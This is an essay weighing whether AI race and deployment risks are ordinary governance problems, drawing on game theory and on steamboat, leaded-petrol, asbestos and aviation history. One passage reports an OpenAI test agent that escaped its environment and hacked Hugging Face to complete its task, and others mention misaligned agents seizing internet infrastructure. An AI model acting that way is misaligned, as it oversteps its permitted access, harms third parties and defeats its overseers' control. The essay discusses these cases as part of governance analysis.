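# Are AI Race and Deployment Risks Ordinary Governance Problems?

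## The objection and the view it answers

Race and deployment risks come from how companies and governments build, release and supervise artificial intelligence (AI). A company may cut its safety tests short because a competitor is about to launch. A hospital may rely on a program that nobody has tested on its own patients' data. A government may lack the legal power to intervene. Some people who think AI could lead to catastrophe see competition, careless use and weak oversight as the main danger.

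Others see this as an old problem. They say that steamboat owners, mine operators and meatpackers also raced each other, and that inspectors, courts, insurers and customers brought them under control. On this view, AI calls for ordinary governance, meaning the established ways of managing a dangerous industry: safety standards, licensing, liability, insurance, market discipline and agreements between states. A governance optimist is someone who expects these tools, with suitable improvements, to manage AI race and deployment risks. Governance optimists may hold almost any view about the technical problems of AI.

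### The coordination-centred view

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out a version of the first view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He warned that a commercial race to the bottom could worsen AI's other risks, including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems. His remedy is largely a plan for coordination. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company that builds frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI's builders and of the societies that govern them, and he rejected the idea that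 building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

The technology critic Dave Karpf pointed out that Amodei has a stake in the answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a few unconstrained companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. He also holds that regulation shapes what markets reward, which is very close to what governance optimists believe. People can therefore agree that the race is dangerous and still disagree about whether ordinary tools can stop it.

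This view differs from the claim that alignment, the task of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, is technically too hard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the contest to build artificial general intelligence, argues that competition could disempower people even if every individual system were aligned. Each firm or government would hand over a little more work and authority to AI to keep up with its rivals, until institutions no longer responded to human control.

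In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can win a race to superintelligence while the technical problem remains unsolved. They also report that policymakers assume engineers are handling the problem, while people in the industry assume regulation will fix it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even a well-regulated industry in which nobody cut corners would build something it could not control, and the only useful rule would be one that stopped the industry from building it.

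In practice the two diagnoses are hard to separate. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, on a set of cybersecurity problems. The agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Amodei treated the episode as misalignment, and feared what a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies might do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not run amok but had cheated to complete its task. Woodward's reading is more compatible with an ordinary engineering failure, the kind that containment rules and inspections exist to prevent.

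In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. In a second scenario, with pragmatic safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not among them. This mildly supports optimism about governance, since the panel evidently thought the race more tractable than risks such as the dangerous capabilities of the systems. These figures are summaries of expert opinion, not observed frequencies. They also reveal little about the chance of human extinction,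 because a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

### Race risk, deployment risk and oversight failure

Race risk is the danger that competition will push firms or states to build or release AI with less care than they would otherwise take. Social media feeds, which use AI to choose what each user sees, are an example that predates chatbots. TikTok's success with these algorithms pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on automated recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are governance optimists, say in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this case went badly, with companies arguably giving safety too little weight and regulators acting slowly. They add that researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds caused.

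Deployment risk is the danger that someone will use a system where it does not work safely. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system, whereas development means building and training it. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as one of its signals, so in testing it was in effect inferring sepsis from a doctor's decision to treat it.

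Oversight failure occurs when the bodies that should check a company lack the information, the legal power or the will to do so. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. The White House intervened, but it had no specific authority to block a model's deployment and no fixed thresholds for deciding when to try, according to *Government control of AI has begun*, by the news site Transformer. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

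### Externalities and the race to the bottom

Two ideas from economics explain why a company might take risks that its staff dislike. An externality is harm that an activity does to people who don't profit from it. A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm or state cuts safety because those that are careful fall behind.

An invented example shows how they fit together. Two AI companies are about to release rival products, and each can test thoroughly or skip the tests. A company that skips while its rival tests takes $20 million of business from that rival. Skipping also creates a risk of accidents with an expected cost of $100 million, but the company itself would bear only $10 million of this. The remaining $90 million is the externality. In millions of dollars, the company's own results are:

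| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 0 | −20 |
| Company skips | +10 | −10 |

The company does better by skipping whatever the rival does. If the rival doesn't skip, the company gains $10 million instead of nothing, and if the rival does, it loses $10 million instead of $20 million. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip and each loses $10 million, while outsiders face expected losses of $180 million. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes this outcome as a collective action problem, in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and their relative positions hardly change.

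Now suppose a court makes each company pay for all the harm it causes. Skipping yields −80 against a careful rival and −100 against a careless one, while testing still yields 0 or −20. Testing is now the better choice in both cases, so the race ends even if neither company becomes more public-spirited. Much of the governance optimists' confidence rests on this reversal. Liability has this effect only if the company can pay $100 million, someone can trace the accident to its cause, and the same law binds both competitors.

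### The tools of ordinary governance

A safety standard is a written description of acceptable practice that an inspector or auditor can use to check a product or factory. Licensing goes further by requiring a regulator's permission to operate. The threat of losing that permission can matter a great deal. For example, the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo when it lost its licence. Approval regulation, the strictest version, allows a company to sell a product only after prescribed tests and a regulator's consent.

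Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts impose it after the harm occurs, but the prospect of having to pay gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Insurance spreads such losses among many policyholders. An insurer loses money when its policyholders have accidents, so it has reason to demand precautions and to charge careless policyholders more.

Market discipline is the pressure that customers, investors and business partners exert by leaving a company with a bad record. It works without government officials but requires people who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Agreements between states extend restraint beyond the reach of any national regulator. They depend on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping their word. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, relies on inspectors from the International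 Atomic Energy Agency.

### Who the governance optimists are

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral researcher there, have stated the objection most fully. They hold that races to the bottom are common in industrial history and respond to well-understood regulation. They want regulators to focus on how particular sectors use AI, while placing some duties, such as transparency, on developers. Where new high-stakes uses appear, they write, "we can and must regulate them." A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell also stressed that they oppose what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but do not extend that objection to laws against AI's present harms.

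They drew the boundary more exactly in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). An intervention is extraordinary to the degree that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers and executive orders. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on that scale, while a licence for every new model would rank high. Instead of extraordinary intervention, they favour resilience, a society's capacity to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. They also concede a weakness in their position: "The problem is we are not great at normal policymaking." In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call for serious reform of institutions that they still regard as a source of stability. They are optimistic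 about what governance can do, which is compatible with a low opinion of what the American government has done so far.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, wants lighter regulation. In his newsletter, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argued against prior approval of AI models after a White House official suggested treating them like new drugs. It favoured voluntary testing, shared standards, information exchange and quick responses to concrete threats. Chilson and Narayanan would both object to a general licensing agency for AI, but they would disagree about how much binding regulation hospitals, banks or carmakers should face when they use AI.

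Ball, who is optimistic about institutions that do not yet exist, is harder to place. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that government authorise private oversight bodies, which AI developers could choose to join in return for protection from some lawsuits. The proposal uses familiar tools, certification and liability law. But Ball thinks that regulating only the uses of AI will not be enough, and that systems as capable as the industry expects will need "qualitatively different governance approaches" from those of the past half-century.

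Advocates of insurance expect underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, to lead. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers can adapt faster than government and will write standards and audit clients because their profits depend on judging risk correctly. All three have a commercial interest in the idea, since Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that develops standards and audits for AI insurance, and Trout consults for it.

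### What might break the precedents

Critics reply that advanced AI has features earlier industries lacked or had in milder form, including speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that four years earlier AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI developers. He also reports that progress has sped up since the summer of 2026 because AI is increasingly able to build its own successors. Legislatures move more slowly, and scholars of regulation call the resulting gap the pacing problem. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that harm comes mainly from deployment, which moves only as fast as organisations do. Critics can point to the Hugging Face break-in as a counterexample, because it happened during a test.

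An AI system is opaque when developers and regulators cannot explain or predict its behaviour from its internal workings. Ball is confident in private oversight, but he lists opacity among the reasons frontier AI differs from earlier technology, and he doubts that researchers will ever solve it completely. An inspector who cannot tell why a system passed a test has weak grounds for expecting it to behave the same way elsewhere.

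The stakes matter because courts, insurers and regulators have mostly learned from accidents that left society functioning. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that worse would follow as capabilities grow. Few companies could pay for a loss of that size, and no court could compensate anyone for human extinction.

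Finally, the competitors include states. A national law can bind every mine or airline in a country, but no authority can hold both the United States and China responsible for the risks they impose on others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents from careless AI adoption to harm mainly the country that allows it, which would give each government its own reason to regulate. They exclude military AI from that argument.

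## The argument premise by premise

Governance optimists seldom lay out their case as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it from four premises:

1. AI companies race and deploy carelessly because the costs of poor safety fall mostly on other people.
2. Earlier dangerous industries had the same defect.
3. Ordinary governance corrected it.
4. AI does not differ from those industries in any way that would stop the correction from working again.

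Optimists conclude that AI race and deployment risks do not require extraordinary measures. The argument depends most on premise 4, that no relevant difference exists, which a critic can refute by finding just one.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) makes the usual case for premise 1, arguing that competitive pressure and externalities lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor explain older races the same way. They add that customers can't easily judge how safe a product is, and workers can't easily judge how safe a factory is, so a company may get no reward for being careful.

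The premise fits some AI risks better than others. A company that sells a faulty diagnostic tool can profit while patients suffer, but a company whose system might kill everyone can't shift all of the harm onto outsiders, since its own staff and owners would die too. People who build such a system anyway presumably think the danger is small, or that a rival would handle it worse. Ordinary governance is better at correcting bad incentives than mistaken beliefs, so the threat of damages would do little to change their minds.

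Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Premise 3 is true of the industries that optimists usually cite, such as mining and meatpacking, although the word "corrected" doesn't convey how long the correction took or how many people died in the meantime.

### Three readings of "ordinary"

Calling the AI race an ordinary problem may mean only that it is a familiar kind of problem, because AI companies cut corners for the same reasons mine owners did. It may mean that known tools such as inspection, licensing or liability could manage the problem if someone applied them. Or it may be a prediction that governments and companies are likely to actually manage it.

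Evidence that the problem is familiar does not establish the prediction. A historian could prove that meatpackers and AI companies face identical incentives without learning anything about what Congress will do next year. Institutions often fail at tasks that everybody understands. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the costs of not modernising it are enormous and obvious.

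Narayanan and Kapoor mostly defend the claim that known tools can manage the problem. They are much more pessimistic about whether government will manage it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they blame the weakness of American policymaking on decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. Both sides of the AI debate support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor could not point to any concrete federal action on any of these. If the federal government has been slow to adopt measures that both sides support, a forecast that it will handle the contested parts of the problem needs separate evidence.

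If ordinary tools would work but nobody will use them in time, an emergency restriction might be the best option left. Kapoor and Narayanan see the attraction, since a president can act alone while better policy needs many agencies and a budget. But they argue that restricting who can build powerful AI would fail anyway, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. This argument against extraordinary measures does not depend on the historical analogy.

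### Why Narayanan and Kapoor accept premise 4

In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its social effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it. People and organisations then decide whether to adopt the products, and use spreads through society as firms, laws and habits adjust. They argue that benefits and risks arise mainly when people use AI. A diagnostic model, for example, cannot misdiagnose patients until someone uses it. Regulators can therefore act at many points, even if invention is very fast.

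They also argue that adoption is slow where mistakes are costly. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason, because developers struggle to anticipate every condition in which a complex model will operate, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, enforce caution. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads put people at risk.

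Organisations change slowly even where nobody's life is at stake. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little by installing electric motors in old buildings. The gains came once they redesigned the factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

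If adoption happens sector by sector, AI races do too. Carmakers compete over robotaxis and social media companies compete for attention, and each contest has its own dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want sector-specific rules. They note that aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards because they could already penalise companies that fell short.

Their last reason concerns attribution, or tracing harm to its cause. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, people know whose car it was, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media feeds is far harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to gather evidence early. This concession qualifies premise 4 considerably, because the difficulty of tracing harm has already delayed correction in one industry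 that runs on AI.

They name other ways their optimism about accidents could be wrong. The competitive benefits of AI might be so great that the usual patterns no longer hold. A company might also grow so large that its failure would cause much of society to fail too, which is one reason they favour decentralisation.

### The boldest adopters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most direct reply. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then advances very rapidly. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor must hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants advice from ChatGPT can just open it. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT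 for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites the social network X, which released an update that left its chatbot, Grok, calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who cite such numbers confuse access with use. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Malpractice suits and professional codes also discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a machine. The Mayo Clinic has adopted AI aggressively but still relies on doctors. Prospect magazine reported in 2025 that the clinic used more than 250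 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than it had nine years earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about medicine. But the more general point about bold adopters still holds, because a few careless hospitals or firms can drive a race to the bottom even when the average across all of them looks reassuring.

The AI Futures Project also has particular adopters in mind: governments, armed forces and, above all, the AI companies themselves. These companies are lightly regulated and unusually good at using AI, and little prevents them from using a new model as soon as it exists. No agency reviews a developer's in-house use of AI the way the FDA reviews medical devices.

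A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research has deployed it, though people often describe this dispute as one about whether development or deployment is more dangerous. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, regulators should watch AI wherever people use it for something consequential, which would include inside the companies that make it. A scheme built around hospitals, airlines and banks leaves out this internal use, and it would not have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

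Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models still face obstacles in the outside world that no amount of technical self-improvement removes. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, they and three contributors to *AI 2027* agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans do, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if someone built and deployed such systems within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

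So premise 4 holds only under a condition. That is more of a problem if regulators can't tell when the condition has lapsed, and Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that people may not recognise artificial general intelligence even after somebody builds it.

### How fast businesses are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the older and newer figures can't be compared directly. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Use in health care and social assistance rose faster, from 18.1% to 27.6%, according to Kent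 Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

These percentages give a corner shop the same weight as a hospital chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimated that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them were probably doing so without a formal decision by their employer, like the doctors who used ChatGPT.

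AI use is still light in many places. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

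On balance, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is gradual, at least for the economy as a whole. It is much weaker evidence that adoption is gradual in consequential work, which their argument depends on, because the Census survey counts a clinic that uses AI to write appointment letters the same as one that uses it to choose drug doses.

AI's ability to do paid work has improved far more quickly than businesses have adopted it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while the share of American businesses using AI grew by roughly two fifths.

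Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap like that, since they have always said that capability can be far ahead of adoption. They have also complained, with reason, that exam-style benchmarks reveal little about real jobs, but that complaint has less force against an index made of real jobs. The new score weakens the explanation that adoption is slow because AI can't do the work. That leaves habit, regulation, fear of liability and doubts about reliability, some of which could weaken quickly once a competitor shows large savings. A freelance client can reject a bad result, whereas a patient may discover a mistake too late, so the index can't show how soon hospitals will rely on AI. It also doesn't measure what AI companies do with their own models.

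Slow adoption offers no protection against some dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. They rely instead on resilience to deal with deliberate misuse.

### The choice of precedents

Narayanan and Kapoor cite garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation as examples of races that regulation ended. But examples chosen because regulation eventually worked can't show how often it works. A fairer sample would include companies that harmed others for generations while regulation failed to stop them.

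Opponents of regulation also select their cases, though the cases are fair warnings about overreach. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to regulate transformative AI, notes that calls to prevent speculative AI risks resemble earlier calls to regulate, or overregulate, nuclear energy. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, before courts and officials reversed course. Encryption later made online banking possible.

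Any fair sample should include leaded petrol. General Motors researchers found in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and drivers could buy the fuel from 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, some after violent delirium. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee examined about 250 men in Ohio over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended safety rules and further study. Sales resumed in 1926. For decades afterwards, an industry-funded laboratory produced most of the research.

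The geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that people's bodies contained far more lead than was natural. American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution limits. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that the fuel had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points.

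Asbestos took even longer. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm done by its dust in 1898. In 1930 a government study of 363 asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them, and Britain introduced dust controls the following year. The rules covered factories that processed the fibre, but not most of the shipyards and building sites where workers installed it. Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and in 1960 researchers in South Africa connected it to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. The United States did not ban chrysotile, the only type it still imported, until 2024. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work.

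Both problems were familiar in kind, and governments had tools that could have managed them. Chemists knew of other ways to stop engine knock, including ethanol. These cases differed from the successes mainly because the harm came long after exposure and was hard to connect to it. The leaded petrol industry caused both quick and slow harm. Some workers died within days of exposure, and after newspapers reported the deaths, sales stopped and factories became safer. The same substance also slightly harmed millions of children, but nobody could identify a particular victim, and there was hardly an unexposed population left to compare them with.

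An AI failure that is sudden and traceable looks more like the poisoned workers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when share prices collapsed within minutes and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. A hiring system that wrongly rejects a few extra applicants at each of thousands of firms looks more like lead, as does a gradual transfer of decisions to AI in which each step seems harmless. The asbestos rules of 1931 had a different problem, because inspectors enforced them in the wrong places. AI rules that covered every hospital but no AI laboratory could repeat that mistake.

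### Who bears the burden of proof

The writer Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", under which government enforces existing law, encourages voluntary standards and otherwise lets companies proceed. Critics must then show that a product is harmful, whereas approval regulation requires the company to show that its product is safe enough.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. This rests on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle is a good reason to demand strong evidence for a ban on open models, but a weaker reason to call every check before release extraordinary. An article in Lawfare observes that most safety-critical technologies are regulated in development, deployment and use together.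 The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover pilots and maintenance. Licensing frontier models might be unwise or premature, but it would have plenty of ordinary precedents.

The history of leaded petrol also suggests splitting the burden of proof. In 1926 the critics had to prove harm while the industry was about to control most of the research, and for forty years the lack of proof was treated as evidence of safety. Whoever can obtain evidence most easily should have to produce it, and for AI that is usually the developer. The government can still be required to justify a prohibition. In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents from *AI 2027* accepted much of this, agreeing that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should evaluate systems during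 training and at the end of it.

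## How earlier industries stopped competing on safety

Damages can end a race to the bottom by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Fines can too, and a simple game-theory model shows how large they would have to be.

### How a penalty ends a race

Two firms sell similar products, and each can either take care or hurry. If both take care, each earns 10. A firm that hurries while its rival takes care gets to market first and earns 14, leaving the rival with 4. If both hurry, neither gains a lead, accidents put customers off, and each earns 6. One firm's earnings are therefore:

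| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes care | 10 | 4 |
| Firm hurries | 14 | 6 |

A firm earns 4 more by hurrying than by being careful if its rival is careful, and 2 more if its rival hurries. Both firms therefore hurry and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both were careful.

Now suppose a regulator fines firms for hurrying. The expected penalty for a firm that hurries is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that is 5, hurrying yields 9 against a careful rival and 1 against a hurried one, so care is better in both cases. Any expected penalty above 4 has this effect. An expected penalty of 3 is too low, because a firm with a careful rival still earns 11 by hurrying. If inspectors catch only one hurried firm in ten, the fine has to exceed 40.

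If the fine for hurrying is high enough, neither firm hurries, so neither pays it and both earn 10 instead of 6. This is why companies sometimes lobby for rules that they would not follow on their own. Unlike damages, the fine can also be imposed before an accident happens. But inspectors must be able to tell when a firm is hurrying.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat accidents led the United States to pass its first federal safety law. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that about 3,270 people died between 1816 and 1848. Most boiler explosions happened at or near docks, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) attributes this to crews trying to save time. They kept the fires burning during stops so that they could leave quickly, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water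 level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That summer Congress passed a law requiring owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. According to a judgment in Federal Cases, the penalty for failing to do so was $500 and loss of the boat's licence. Congress also barred anyone with an interest in making steam engines or boilers from serving as an inspector.

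The 1838 law failed anyway, and Langlois and his co-authors found no statistically significant effect on explosions or deaths. Owners paid the inspector $5 per inspection, his only income from the work, and the Act set no criteria for passing a boiler. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing about a boiler's strength just by looking at it. In the game's terms, the expected penalty for hurrying was close to zero. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few people sued, partly because so many owners had no assets a court could seize.

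The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress legislated again. That death toll looks too high for boiler explosions alone. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the entry may include other waters or other kinds of accident.

The new law created a federal inspection service under nine supervising inspectors (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). The government now paid for inspections. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test instead of exploding. Inspectors could order repairs at any time, and Congress told officials to withhold papers from any passenger steamboat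 that did not comply.

Inspectors also licensed engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months. Steamboat owners pushed for licensing, and Langlois and his co-authors suggest that it may have freed them from a prisoner's dilemma, a game like the one above, in which each owner gained by hiring cheap, unqualified engineers.

This time the law worked. Had the trend from before 1852 continued, there would have been an estimated 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853. The actual figure was 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with an estimated 3.7 without the law and an actual 2.2, because the rate was already falling before the law passed.

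Explosions per mile had been falling since the 1820s, without any effective regulation, as craftsmen improved engines and owners learned from experience. This complicates the optimists' account. Around 1850 many boats also acquired "doctor pumps", which kept feeding water to the boiler at the dock, and these may explain some of the improvement attributed to the Act. Research also helped. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to blow up test boilers in a quarry, and the experiments disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Only 500 copies of the report were printed, but a government study of 1849 reprinted long extracts in 10,000 copies. Langlois and his co-authors think this research may have saved more lives than the inspectors did. If so, publicly funded tests of AI could be worthwhile even where legislators can't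 agree on rules.

The Act did not remove the temptation to hurry, either. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons, and over 1,100 died. The army was paying for each soldier carried home, and the captain had accepted a quick patch on a leaking boiler rather than risk losing the men to another boat.

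### Commercial aviation

Aviation regulation began earlier in the industry's life and with the industry's support. Aircraft makers and airlines believed the public would not fly without federal safety rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Department of Commerce the power to license pilots, certify aircraft as fit to fly and investigate accidents.

Putting all three jobs in one department created a conflict of interest. When a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri in 1935 and killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the department's Bureau of Air Commerce blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the Bureau, which ran the radio beacons and weather reports that the pilots had relied on. In 1938 Congress gave accident investigation to a separate Air Safety Board, which lasted only two years. Today's investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, dates from 1967 and became fully independent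 under a 1974 law. It doesn't write the safety rules and can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, so it has less reason to hide a regulator's mistakes.

In December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later required alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1976, NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses so that other airlines could learn from them.

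Flying became far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Jet engines, simulators and better weather forecasts contributed, so regulation doesn't account for all of the improvement. But certification kept airlines from saving money by leaving out a required alarm.

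### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing, at risk of losing a large order from American Airlines, decided in 2011 to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It wanted the 737 MAX to be similar enough to earlier models that pilots would not need simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots did need that training.

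The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for reviewing it did not know. By law, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA's analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days later. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on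 the agency's behalf.

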